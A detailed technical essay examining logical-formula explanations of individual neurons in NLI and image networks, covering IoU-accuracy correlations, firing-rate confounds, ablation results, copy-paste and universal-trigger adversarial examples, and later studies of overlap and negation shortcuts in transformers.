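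A neuron can have a high IoU score without responding to one coherent concept. Unit 31 is polysemantic, with a formula that covers pool tables, arcade machines and television cameras, yet it scores 0.126 at length 10. Unit 6, which responds to domes, scores 0.098. In the paper's appendix, 14 units with clearly related concepts average 0.100 at length 3, while 11 of the polysemantic units average 0.075. The first group scores higher on average, as expected, but the two groups overlap a good deal.

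These judgements apply only to the top 0.5% of activations. La Rosa and colleagues found a formula for each of five activation ranges and called a unit polysemantic unless all five formulas were related. They classed about 85% of 128 units as polysemantic by that standard, but warn that the evaluation is subjective. Requiring all five formulas to be related would raise the figure in any case.

### Why Mu and Andreas expected opposite signs

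Mu and Andreas attribute the two results to the concepts that the formulas could include. People had labelled the images with things that matter for recognising a place, so a neuron that closely matches those labels is probably doing something useful. In NLI, the formulas could include only words, parts of speech and word overlap. Inference requires more than these features, so they call most of the descriptions "spurious by definition". They argue that a neuron closely matched by a simple rule is probably following a spurious correlation, and that the model's lower accuracy reflects this.

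The first NeurIPS reviewer of Mu and Andreas's paper asked whether a weak relation between explanations and accuracy might mean that individual neurons contribute little to accuracy or that the method had failed to find the right explanations. Mu and Andreas replied that the chosen concepts define what "interpretability" means in the experiment, so if one set of concepts shows no relation to accuracy, another might be more informative.

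That is a fair description of the method, but it makes the explanation hard to test. A positive correlation between interpretability and accuracy can mean that the concepts suit the task, a negative correlation can mean that they are shortcuts, and no correlation can mean that someone should try other concepts. The explanation would be easier to test if researchers decided in advance which concepts were legitimate and predicted the sign of the correlation for each group of concepts.

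The two concept lists also differ in a way that could affect the signs. The image list includes the names of places, and naming the place is the network's task. Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, count 468 scene labels among the 1,093 concepts they used from the same image dataset. In Mu and Andreas's image network, 100 neurons have one of the ten most common single labels, and 55 of these are labelled with a kind of place, such as "corridor", "bathroom" or "airport terminal". A neuron that closely matches "bathroom" may be on mainly for typical bathrooms, which the network is likely to recognise.

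The NLI list has no comparable concepts, which would be "this pair is an entailment" and "this pair is a contradiction". The positive correlation might therefore shrink if the image search could use only objects, parts and colours.

### Shortcuts usually give the right answer on SNLI

A more basic problem with the shortcut explanation is that the usual shortcuts work well on the SNLI validation set, where Mu and Andreas measured accuracy. Crowd workers wrote this set in the same way as the training data. Most hypotheses with "sleeping" are contradictions, and the recurrent model that Gururangan and colleagues tested did much better on pairs with helpful cues than on the rest. If a neuron fires on a reliable cue word, the model should therefore be more accurate than usual when that neuron is on.

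The model would do worse only if the neuron fired on many pairs where the shortcut fails. This could happen with a crude rule, such as counting low word overlap as evidence against entailment, but it is less likely with a rule based on the word "sleeping" or "nobody".

The neurons with the highest scores aren't the clearest shortcut neurons. Of the seven NLI neurons in the paper's main text, unit 99, for word overlap, and unit 870, the gender-sensitive one, have the lowest scores at length 5. The unexplained unit 473 has the highest. Unit 39, for "nobody", comes second, but it probably activates for too few pairs to be included in the correlation.

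Similarly, units 71 and 0 in the appendix score well with formulas that start from a singular noun in the premise, which most captions contain. These scores are for formulas of length 5, while the main correlation uses length 3, so the units' ranking may differ somewhat. Still, a high score in this network often goes with a very general formula.

### How firing rates and labels could produce a negative correlation

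An always-true formula gets a score equal to the neuron's firing rate, so the score favours neurons that are often on. This could produce a negative correlation between interpretability and accuracy if the model were also less accurate when those neurons were on. Differences between the three labels could cause this lower accuracy.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three labels are equally common and that the model correctly labels 85% of entailments, 74% of neutral pairs and 84% of contradictions. Compare two neurons whose formulas are both always true:

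| The neuron is on for | Firing rate | IoU score | Model's accuracy while it is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| every contradiction | 33% | 0.33 | 84% |
| every entailment and every neutral pair | 67% | 0.67 | 79.5% |

The second neuron has a higher score and a lower accuracy, although neither formula describes anything and neither neuron uses a shortcut. Unit 473 may be like the second neuron. In a layer with many neurons like these two, score and accuracy would be negatively correlated.

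The effect of formula length also fits this explanation. With only one concept, many of the NLI labels are as general as "the premise contains a singular noun", so the score depends heavily on the firing rate. Longer formulas capture more of what distinguishes one neuron from another, and the correlation weakens. Mu and Andreas attribute the same trend to the simplest formulas being the most spurious. The trend alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

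A partial correlation would measure how much of the result survives after allowing for firing rate:

r(score, accuracy, given rate) = [r(score, accuracy) − r(score, rate) × r(accuracy, rate)] ÷ √[(1 − r(score, rate)²) × (1 − r(accuracy, rate)²)]

Mu and Andreas report only the first correlation on the right-hand side, −0.60. If score and firing rate had a correlation of 0.9, the result would depend on the correlation between accuracy and firing rate. With a correlation of −0.67, the numerator would be almost zero and firing rate would explain the whole reported correlation, but with −0.40, the partial correlation would still be −0.60. Settling the question therefore requires the firing rates, which anyone could compute from the released code.

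The image experiment largely avoids this problem because every neuron there is on at 0.5% of locations. Some variation remains, since one neuron's 0.5% may be spread over many pictures and another's concentrated in a few. But the fixed rate also means that the image experiment covers only the strongest activations, while the NLI experiment covers every positive one.

Weaker activations in image networks behave rather like the NLI neurons. For a ResNet-18, La Rosa and colleagues found an average IoU score of 0.27 in the lowest range of activations and 0.09 in the highest. The formulas for the lowest range were mostly combinations of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the search returned the same kind of formula for untrained networks. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) reports a similar fall, from 0.219 to 0.070, in another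 test of a ResNet-18.

In these networks, the least informative formulas had the highest scores. If Mu and Andreas had counted every positive activation in the image network, its scores would probably also have depended much more on firing rate, and their correlation with accuracy might have been quite different.

### The image correlation with another measure

Makinwa and colleagues repeated the image comparison on a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, but changed the set of images on which they measured accuracy. Mu and Andreas had used the inputs where the neuron was on. Makinwa and colleagues measured accuracy once on the images where the neuron was on or the formula applied (the union), and once on the images where both held (the intersection).

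They also compared IoU with *detection accuracy*. Among images with a part that a formula describes, detection accuracy is the share in which the unit fires on that part. A longer formula can raise IoU by covering more of the places where a unit fires, but it can lower detection accuracy if the unit often doesn't fire on the added concepts. With three concepts instead of one, IoU was higher for 99.8% of the units, while detection accuracy was higher for only 43%.

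| Formulas | Measure | Correlation with accuracy, union | Correlation with accuracy, intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum length 3 | IoU | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Maximum length 3 | Detection accuracy | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Search stops when detection accuracy stops rising | IoU | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| Search stops when detection accuracy stops rising | Detection accuracy | 0.34 | 0.53 |

The IoU correlation on the union is close to the 0.31 that Mu and Andreas found with longer formulas, so the positive relation seems to be real. It is also fragile, because it falls to about zero when the formulas and the set of images change. In the image network, the effect of formula length depends on how formula quality is measured. The IoU correlation generally rose with formula length, as in the original experiment, while the correlation for detection accuracy fell.

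Detection accuracy would not be a simple remedy for NLI, because a neuron that is on for 60% of pairs would score about 0.6 on a comparable measure with any formula unrelated to it.

### What happens when researchers remove units

Mu and Andreas measure a neuron's accuracy as the whole model's accuracy on the inputs for which the neuron is on, so their finding that the NLI neurons they can explain better "are *less* accurate" is about the model's performance on those inputs. Two neurons that are on for the same pairs would get the same figure, even if one pushed the model towards the right answer and the other away from it, as units 257 and 386 do on the pair about the pharmacy. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, also notes that the method leaves a neuron's effect on the output unclear.

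Removing a neuron measures its contribution more directly, and researchers have often done this in image models. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that removing units that responded mainly to one class hurt performance no more than removing less selective units.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, showed that removing a unit can barely change overall accuracy but greatly reduce accuracy on particular classes. They removed a unit that responded to beds from AlexNet, an older image network trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and by 15% for bedrooms.

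They also compared the damage with each unit's IoU score for its best single concept. Units with lower scores caused larger drops in overall accuracy, while units with higher scores caused larger drops in the class that suffered most. So the units with better labels contributed less to overall accuracy in this network, although the positive correlation in ResNet-18 might suggest the opposite. The results don't directly contradict each other, because the networks and formula lengths differ, but they show why accuracy while a neuron is active can't be used to measure the neuron's contribution.

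Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, looked instead at how many classes each unit mattered to. In VGG-16, another image network, units among the four most important for several classes tended to have higher IoU scores than those that mattered to one class or none. When the 20 units most important for ski resorts were removed, accuracy at telling whether a scene was a ski resort fell from 81.4% to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

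Results for language models may differ. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) cites work in which removing units that respond to linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that removing only one unit at a time could explain the conflicting results, partly because other units may carry the same information. The same may be true of the NLI network, since several of its neurons respond to the same cue words.

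Mu and Andreas ask whether pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller, tends to remove the "lower quality" neurons. They also ask whether training a network to have more interpretable neurons would improve its performance. If the negative correlation arises because the more interpretable neurons reduce accuracy, such training could make an NLI network worse unless the neurons' concepts changed too.

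### Checks that could settle the question for NLI

Firing rate is the easiest to control for. Every neuron in the NLI analysis is on for at least 500 of the 10,000 pairs, so one could treat each neuron as on only for the 500 pairs that activate it most, then search for new formulas and recompute the correlation. An always-true formula would then score 0.05 for every neuron. If the correlation stayed near −0.60, differences in firing rate couldn't be the cause.

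To correct separately for the mix of labels, one could calculate each neuron's expected accuracy from the correct labels of the pairs that activate it, and subtract this from its actual accuracy. In the invented example above, both neurons would then have a difference of zero. Measuring both score and accuracy on new pairs would also keep chance matches from affecting the ranking.

If a negative correlation remained after these corrections, the next step would be to remove several neurons at once, since others may duplicate the effect of any single neuron, and test the model on HANS. The control would be to remove the same number of randomly chosen neurons with similar firing rates. If the removed neurons carry a shortcut, accuracy should fall on SNLI and rise on the HANS pairs where the shortcut fails.

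Higher accuracy on the HANS pairs where the overlap rule fails wouldn't by itself show that the model had become better at inference. Unit 99 raises the score for entailment, so removing it makes the model answer "entailment" less often on any pair that activates it. That alone would raise accuracy on those HANS pairs. The result would be convincing only if the model lost much less accuracy on the pairs where "entailment" is correct than it gained on the others.

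HANS would also miss the neurons for "sleeping" and similar words, because its pairs were built to test word overlap. The SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong would be a better test of those neurons.

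## Adversarial examples written from the formulas

If a neuron fires on "nobody" and favours contradiction, adding "nobody" to a hypothesis should push the model towards contradiction, even when that answer is wrong. Mu and Andreas made four such test cases for the NLI network and four for the image network. They call these "copy-paste" adversarial examples because a person visibly edits a sentence or pastes part of one picture into another, whereas standard adversarial examples use changes too small for people to notice.

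The recipe for sentences is short:

1. Choose a neuron whose formula looks like a shortcut and which has a large class weight for one label.
2. Take an SNLI pair that the model labels correctly.
3. Edit one sentence so that the correct label changes, the formula is true, and the label that the neuron favours is wrong.
4. Run the model on the edited pair and see whether it gives the neuron's label anyway.

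### The four NLI examples

| Unit | Original pair | Edit | Correct label | Model's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen. → The ladies are cooking. | The hypothesis becomes "Nobody but the ladies are cooking." | entailment, then neutral | entailment, then contradiction |
| 133 | 5 women sit around a table doing some crafts. → 5 women sit around a table. | The hypothesis gains "near a couch". | entailment, then neutral | entailment, then contradiction |
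| 15 | A blond woman is holding 2 golf balls while reaching down into a golf hole. → A blond woman is sitting down. | The premise loses everything after "golf balls". | contradiction, then neutral | contradiction both times |
| 941 | Two people are sitting in a station. → A couple of people are inside and not standing. | In the premise, "station" becomes "pool". | entailment, then neutral | entailment both times |

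For units 39 and 133, the edit puts a cue word into the hypothesis. The correct label changes to neutral, but the model changes its answer to contradiction, as the formula predicted. A couch near the table doesn't conflict with anything in the premise, so the mistake suggests that the model associates the cue word with contradiction.

For units 15 and 941, the cue word was already in the hypothesis, and the edit changes only the premise. Both formulas are true before and after the edit, so they predict that the neuron stays on, and the model's answer did stay the same. The unchanged answer is weaker evidence because it has many possible causes. The premise may have little effect on this model in general, or the model may have learned that people with golf balls in their hands are usually standing. The result also doesn't show which word of the hypothesis mattered.

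A second sentence with the same correct label but no cue word would help in each case:

- "Just the ladies are cooking" means the same as the sentence with "nobody".
- "Near a window" adds as much to the scene as "near a couch".
- With the shortened golf premise, "A blond woman is wearing a watch" is as uncertain as "A blond woman is sitting down".

If the model also answered "contradiction" for these, the cue words would not be the reason. Mu and Andreas don't report such controls.

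The edits to the premise also depend more on the new labels, and Mu and Andreas do not report using independent annotators for these. Someone who imagined an indoor pool might accept that the two people are "inside", which would make the model's answer of entailment right. The example with "nobody" is safer, because contradiction would be wrong even if an annotator chose entailment instead of neutral because the caption mentions no other cooks.

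### How far unit 39 can move the answer

Each point of activation in unit 39 shifts the gap between the scores for contradiction and entailment by 0.164. Mu and Andreas don't give the neuron's activation on the edited pair, but the example activations they print for other neurons mostly lie between 20 and 45. As an illustration, an activation of 25 would shift the gap by

25 × 0.164 = 4.1

and multiply the ratio of contradiction's probability to entailment's by *e*^4.1, or about 60. The effect depends heavily on the assumed activation:

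| Assumed activation | Contradiction against entailment | Contradiction against neutral |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | × 5 | × 2.7 |
| 25 | × 60 | × 12 |
| 40 | × 700 | × 55 |

Even a factor of 60 might not change the model's answer, depending on the starting probabilities. Suppose that without unit 39 the model would give entailment 90%, neutral 8% and contradiction 2%. An activation of 25 would change these to about 36%, 16% and 48%, so the answer would become contradiction. If the model had started at 97%, 2.5% and 0.5%, the answer would still be entailment, with about 70%.

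The word "nobody" also affects other neurons. The formula for unit 70, which favours contradiction, is false for the cooking pair before the edit and true afterwards, because the edited hypothesis contains "nobody" and shares almost no words with the premise. The formula for unit 473, which counts against contradiction, changes from true to false.

If unit 70 switched on at 25 and unit 473 fell from 25 to zero, together they would multiply the ratio of contradiction to entailment by about 220, compared with 60 for unit 39. Starting from probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, the model would answer "contradiction" even with unit 39 switched off. The two formulas may not predict the neurons' behaviour on this pair, but the example shows how easily "nobody" could change the answer without unit 39.

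### Testing whether the neuron carried the effect

The edited inputs, which the third NeurIPS reviewer of Mu and Andreas's paper described as a test of causality, test the effect of the word rather than the neuron. Testing the neuron's effect would require changing its activation while keeping everything else the same.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, describe a way to do this. They run a model on one input but give a single neuron the activation it had on another, then check whether the output changes as the neuron's explanation predicts. For the cooking pair, there are two useful swaps:

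- Run the edited pair, but give unit 39 its activation from the original pair. If the model no longer answers "contradiction", the mistake depended on unit 39.
- Run the original pair, but give unit 39 its activation from the edited pair. If the model now answers "contradiction", unit 39 is enough to change the answer by itself.

Both swaps require only a new softmax calculation.

Huang and colleagues applied their tests to GPT-4's explanations of single neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. They sampled 300 neurons from those with the highest-scoring explanations. The explanations predicted when the neurons fired with a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. But when the researchers swapped activations, they found no evidence that the neurons carried the explained concepts to the output. An explanation can therefore predict a neuron's firing fairly well without identifying what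 the model uses. Unit 39 can still affect the answer, since its class weights connect it directly to the output.

The formulas helped to produce the wrong answers in the four examples, but this doesn't show that the chosen neurons caused those answers. The examples are therefore compatible with Mu and Andreas's own warning about causal claims.

### Blue water and a pasted igloo

The image examples were made the same way. One of the neurons that contribute most to the answer "swimming hole" fires on water that isn't blue. When Mu and Andreas coloured the water blue, the answer changed to "grotto" in many of the networks they tried, although they had chosen the neuron by examining only one, a ResNet-18. They suspect a bias in the data, because all the networks were trained on the same photographs.

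Another neuron contributes to "clean room" but also fires on ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the ResNet-18's prediction to "clean room". The other networks did not make this mistake, so it seems specific to the ResNet-18. In the remaining two examples, a cradle pasted into a picture of a street produced "fire escape", and washing machines pasted into a picture of a forest path produced "viaduct".

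After a reviewer asked, Mu and Andreas tested in an appendix how much the position and size of a pasted picture mattered. If the picture was too small, the answer usually didn't change. At larger sizes, the igloo worked quite reliably and the cradle less so. The washing machines sometimes produced "aqueduct" instead.

### How much four examples can show

The fourth reviewer called the examples "tantalizing" but found it unclear what to make of them with "no large-scale measurements, tables, or graphs". This criticism is fair because Mu and Andreas don't say how many edits they tried before choosing the four NLI examples, so readers can't work out a success rate. Even if they had tried only four, a method that works 47% of the time would succeed on all four about one time in twenty.

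Later work on images shows that a single successful attack can be misleading. In *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) call the earlier attacks, including those by Mu and Andreas, "simple proofs of concept". They automated the search for pictures that change an image network's answer when pasted into another image. For each of 5,000 pairs of an original class and a wrong target class, they chose ten natural pictures and tested each on 50 images.

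In all but one of the 5,000 combinations, at least one picture produced the intended mistake on at least one image. But only 6.9% of the 50,000 pictures had a success rate of at least 50%. An automated search over thousands of pictures has more chances to succeed by luck than a person with a formula does. Still, each NLI example is one success on one sentence pair, which is weak evidence that the edit works in general.

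### Trigger words found by automatic search

A year before the formulas appeared, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, had measured the effect of cue words on whole SNLI test sets. They looked for a *universal trigger*, a word that leads to a chosen wrong label when someone puts it in front of any hypothesis. Their search works as follows:

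1. Put the word "the" in front of every hypothesis in a batch.
2. Compute the model's loss for the chosen wrong label, which is low when the model gives that label a high probability. Then compute the gradient, which describes how the loss would change if the vector for "the" changed slightly.
3. Use the gradient to estimate the loss for every other word in the vocabulary, and try the most promising ones.
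4. Keep the best replacement and repeat with new batches.

The estimate in step 3 is a linear approximation:

change in loss ≈ (new word's vector − old word's vector) · gradient

The search avoids running the model once for every word in the vocabulary. It needs access to the model's gradients, but it doesn't require anyone to examine neurons or list concepts.

Wallace and colleagues searched with two models, ESIM and one called Decomposable Attention, and then tested the triggers on a third model that the search had not used. This third model was a version of Decomposable Attention with ELMo, a method that represents each word in its context. Some of the results on the test set were:

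| Correct label | Word added | ESIM accuracy, before and after | Third model's accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | nobody | 89.49% → 0.03% | 90.88% → 0.50% |
| Neutral | nobody | 84.62% → 0.53% | 83.04% → 13.61% |
| Contradiction | joyously | 86.31% → 73.31% | 85.17% → 60.67% |

The ordinary Decomposable Attention model labelled 99.43% of the entailment pairs as contradictions when "nobody" was added in front. This result is much stronger evidence of the word's effect than the single sentence about cooking.

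The accuracies have a weakness that the hand-written examples avoid. Wallace and colleagues compare the model's answer with the original label, but the added word may change the correct label. "Sad" was one of their best triggers for entailment pairs, and a hypothesis that adds sadness to the scene may be neutral. Adding "nobody" to the front makes most hypotheses ungrammatical, and a person might reasonably read the result as a denial. By contrast, the hand-written "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" is an ordinary sentence, and contradiction is clearly the wrong label.

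Inserting any word can also lower a model's accuracy somewhat. Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, included a control with random words. Their model, ELECTRA-small, labelled 90.23% of entailment pairs correctly without an added word, 71.20% with a random word and 25.78% with a trigger word. Accuracy therefore fell by about 19 points with a random word and 64 with a trigger word. The 45-point difference is better evidence of an effect specific to the trigger words than the full 64-point drop.

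Contradictions held up much better in both experiments. Verma and Agarwal suggest that contradiction hypotheses already contain more words that point to their label, so one extra word often can't outweigh them. But a stronger attack in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020), which used more natural-sounding triggers, lowered ESIM's accuracy on contradictions to 26.78%.

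### What a formula adds to a list of cue words

For "nobody", the formula adds little to what was already known. Wallace and colleagues found that their triggers closely matched the words with high PMI, a measure of how strongly a word is tied to a label. They also tried words directly from the PMI ranking for contradiction, and "no", "tv" and "naked" lowered the accuracy of Decomposable Attention on entailment pairs to 2.26%, 1.45% and 3.77%. Anyone with the training data can produce that ranking by counting words, without access to the model.

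Trial and error also works well against a model that judges whether film reviews are positive. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) sampled words at random and kept those that raised the model's loss most. Three such words lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to 11%, while the gradient search lowered it to 9%.

Word counts and trial and error still require somebody to choose what to count or insert. Chan, Amini and El-Assady (2023), in *Which Spurious Correlations Impact Reasoning in NLI Models?*, built a dashboard that instead finds SNLI pairs the model has trouble with and displays similar pairs with a different label. The user looks for a pattern, asks GPT-3 for new pairs of the same kind, and revises them using feedback on how difficult they are for the model. This method doesn't involve examining individual neurons.

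Chan and colleagues found that a model may answer "neutral" whenever the hypothesis adds a detail. In their example, the premise describes a man "wearing only red pants" and the hypothesis puts him in a black shirt. The word "only" makes this a contradiction, but the model answered "neutral". A search over formulas could include "only" as a concept, but it has no concept for an added detail.

In a small test, a model trained on WaNLI, a dataset meant to make NLI models more robust, was only about 30% accurate on Chan and colleagues' new pairs. They had revised the pairs to be difficult, so this figure doesn't estimate how often the model fails on ordinary sentences. The dashboard and the formulas both help people find weaknesses but don't measure how common they are.

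Formulas should be most useful for shortcuts that involve both the premise and the hypothesis. A universal trigger can't exploit word overlap, because the same added word can't make every hypothesis more like its own premise. Wallace and colleagues suspect this is why their triggers rarely changed an answer to entailment. A person with the formula for unit 99 could write a hypothesis that nearly copies its premise but doesn't follow from it, although HANS already contains thousands of such sentences. All four of Mu and Andreas's NLI examples rely on a cue in the hypothesis, so they don't use this advantage.

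Unit 870, whose formula mainly requires "man" in the premise and not in the hypothesis, would be a better test. Consider this pair, adapted from one of the neuron's examples:

- Premise: A man in a hat is working with flowers.
- Hypothesis: A person is working with flowers.

The correct label is entailment, but the pair satisfies the formula for unit 870, which makes the model more likely to answer "contradiction" when it fires. The hypothesis contains no known cue for contradiction, and the overlap of 60% is too low to satisfy the formula for unit 99. If unit 870 fired strongly on many such pairs and the model often answered "contradiction", the search would have found a shortcut that counting words in hypotheses could not reveal. If the unit stayed off but fired when "person" was changed to "woman", it would be responding to a real mismatch between the sentences, and the formula would be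 a poor guide for writing adversarial examples.

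## What is known about the same shortcuts in transformers

Transformers had already overtaken recurrent networks on NLI when Mu and Andreas published their formulas in 2020. It is still unknown whether single neurons in a transformer follow the same shortcuts. Two searches of arXiv found no study that repeats the formula search on a transformer trained for NLI, but they did not cover the wider web or the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing papers. La Rosa and Gilpin, who developed the optimal version of the formula search, leave transformers and tasks outside vision to future work.

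The NLI version of the logical-formula method needed only words, tags and word overlap. The image version needs images with labelled regions, which is why *CoSy* (2024), which evaluates descriptions of neurons, calls the method mainly applicable to convolutional neurons. Rerunning the NLI version on BERT would mostly require a new definition of when a neuron is "on". The values that BERT's classifier receives lie between −1 and 1, and a strongly negative value can matter as much as a strongly positive one, so zero is no longer a natural cut-off.

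### Formulas for a whole classifier

The closest recent work keeps the logical formulas and drops the neurons. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, look for true-or-false patterns that a whole classifier relies on:

1. A language model reads unlabelled training pairs and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that is true or false of any pair.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with one label, and a second set of pairs must confirm the link.
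3. The researchers check whether the classifier gives that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
4. GPT-4o edits pairs so that the pattern disappears and the correct label stays the same. The researchers then measure how far the probability of the associated label falls.

On MultiNLI this produced ten patterns, including three versions of word overlap for entailment, negation in the hypothesis for contradiction, and hypothesis length for neutral. Mu and Andreas's search did not include a concept for length, so it could not have found the length pattern.

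Step 4 confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a transformer with the same basic design and more extensive pretraining. The three patterns confirmed only for BERT all point to contradiction. A model does not necessarily use a strong cue in its training data. Neither model relied on the tenth pattern, in which the premise contains "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never" or "no", even though this pattern multiplies the odds of contradiction by ten in the data.

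These edits are better evidence than the four copy-paste examples, because the correct label is supposed to stay fixed and the researchers average over many pairs. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the label. An edit can still change other things about a sentence, and when a pair contained several patterns, GPT-4o removed them together, so Ravuru and Srivastava treat each measured effect as an upper limit on what one pattern contributes.

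### How strong the overlap shortcut is

Transformers still make the overlap mistake, but how often depends heavily on the test. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, fine-tuned two transformers on MultiNLI and tested them on two sets of high-overlap pairs. The sets were HANS and the MultiNLI development pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words also occur in the premise.

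| Model | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | MultiNLI, entailment | MultiNLI, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

A model that always answered "entailment" when overlap was high would score zero in both non-entailment columns. RoBERTa-large scores well above zero on MultiNLI pairs, so it doesn't always follow this rule. Joshi and colleagues point out that the HANS pairs also require grammar that is rare in MultiNLI, such as the passive in "The senators were helped by the managers". Some of the errors may come from unfamiliar constructions.

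Unfamiliar grammar can't be the whole explanation. A model that couldn't parse the sentences would make mistakes in both directions, but both models are almost perfect on the HANS pairs where entailment is correct. When most words match, the models seem to answer "entailment" unless they detect a reason not to, which fits the figures better than a fixed rule. On MultiNLI, that reason is often just a negation in the premise that the hypothesis lacks. The 93.6% may therefore overstate how well RoBERTa-large compares two sentences, and the 56.2% may overstate how much it relies on overlap.

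Researchers were still using HANS to measure this weakness in 2026. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), a model trained on MultiNLI scores 59.0% on all of HANS, where guessing gives 50%. Training against one shortcut lowered the score to 56.6%, and training against more, up to six, raised it to 62.3%. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) fine-tunes LLaMA and Qwen, two families of larger language models, on a small part of MultiNLI. Its training method improves their HANS accuracy mainly on the non-entailment pairs, which suggests that these models made the same mistake.

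All of these models learned the task from MultiNLI. A chat model that labels pairs from an instruction may not have picked up the same default, so the HANS scores of the trained models don't carry over to it. The evidence on overlap in instructed models is less direct. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) approximates overlap with Levenshtein distance, the minimum number of single-character edits that turn one sentence into the other. Language models tended to do worse on pairs with less overlap and longer sentences, and their good results on metaphors may partly reflect high overlap. This is only a correlation, and pairs that share few words may simply be harder.

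### Ignoring "not" and overreacting to it

A model can make two opposite mistakes with negation. It can ignore the negation, as when it completes "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird", or give it too much weight, as when it answers "contradiction" just because the hypothesis contains "not". Unit 39 and the "nobody" triggers concern the second mistake. A model can make either mistake without the other, so a study of one is weak evidence about the other.

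Joshi and colleagues use two measures to separate legitimate use of a word from a shortcut. A feature has a high *probability of necessity* for a label if changing it would usually change the label, and a high *probability of sufficiency* if adding it to other examples would usually produce the label. For example, the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time". Removing "not" removes the contradiction, so any competent reader depends on the word. But adding "not" to an arbitrary hypothesis often doesn't produce a contradiction. Negation is necessary in many pairs but sufficient in few, and a model that treats it as sufficient is using a shortcut.

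The edits in *UNMASK* come closest to testing this for NLI. They remove the negation but keep the correct label, as changing "is not moving" to "is standing still" would. Negation in the hypothesis must be among BERT's nine confirmed patterns, because the only pattern that failed was the combination with "always" and "every". BERT therefore treats negation partly as a cue for contradiction. The three studies below examine the insides of models instead, but they use unfinished sentences or direct questions, with no premise, hypothesis or contradiction label.

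#### Attention heads in GPT-2

Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, studied the smallest GPT-2 model with 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentence openings. For each pair they measured how the probability of the same next word changed:

NES = log p(word after the affirmative opening) − log p(word after the negated opening)

They then looked for the attention heads responsible. An attention head brings information from earlier words to the current position. Using sentences about abilities ("can jump", "cannot jump"), they ran the model on the negated opening but replaced a head's output with its output from the affirmative opening, a technique called activation patching. Patching heads in layers 4 to 6 caused the largest shifts. Setting the outputs of the strongest heads to zero raised the NES, while removing random heads had little effect.

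It is unclear what a higher NES means. Al Mofael and colleagues count every positive score as a failure, and report failure on 100% of the sentences about capital cities. But a model that understands "not" *should* find "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is not" than after "The capital of France is", and that gives a positive score. The average for capitals was 2.04, so the capital's name was typically almost eight times as likely without the negation, which looks more like success than failure.

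The same problem affects the removal test. If a positive score is good, removing the heads made the model respect negation more. One passage in the paper suggests that the heads may favour affirmative statements and that removing them could help. On xNot360, an outside set of 360 pairs, removal instead lowered the average score from 0.762 to 0.755, which changes the typical probability ratio only from 2.14 to 2.13. The experiment is decent evidence that a few middle-layer heads affect how GPT-2 continues negated sentences, but it doesn't establish whether those heads help the model understand such sentences.

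#### Late layers that override "not"

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, use a clearer measure. They wrote 162 questions in four forms each, with and without a negation, and gave each version a right and a wrong answer. A model is correct if it scores the right answer higher than the wrong one, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

They also restricted attention from a chosen layer onwards, so that each position could attend only to itself and the first token, which carries no useful information.

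| Model | Accuracy without negation | Accuracy with negation | With negation, late attention cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 65.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 68.7% |

For at least 95% of the questions, adding the negation shifted the models towards the right answer, though not always far enough. The improvement in the last column suggests that late attention heads restore the usual association, such as "bird" after "fly". Zhou and colleagues call this a shortcut, but it means ignoring "not", whereas the SNLI shortcut gives the word too much weight. They say their analysis doesn't cover "nobody".

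The last column somewhat overstates performance, because it reports each model's best layer on the same questions. Even so, about a third of the answers are wrong.

The researchers looked in the middle layers of Llama-3.1 and Mistral for two ways of handling a phrase such as "not gas". The model could strengthen the alternative ("solid") or suppress "gas" itself. They found signs of the first in over 80% of examples and of the second in over 30%. They counted an example if, in at least one of nine layers, another language model judged at least one of the ten strongest words relevant. This standard is lenient, so comparing the two figures is more informative than looking at either alone.

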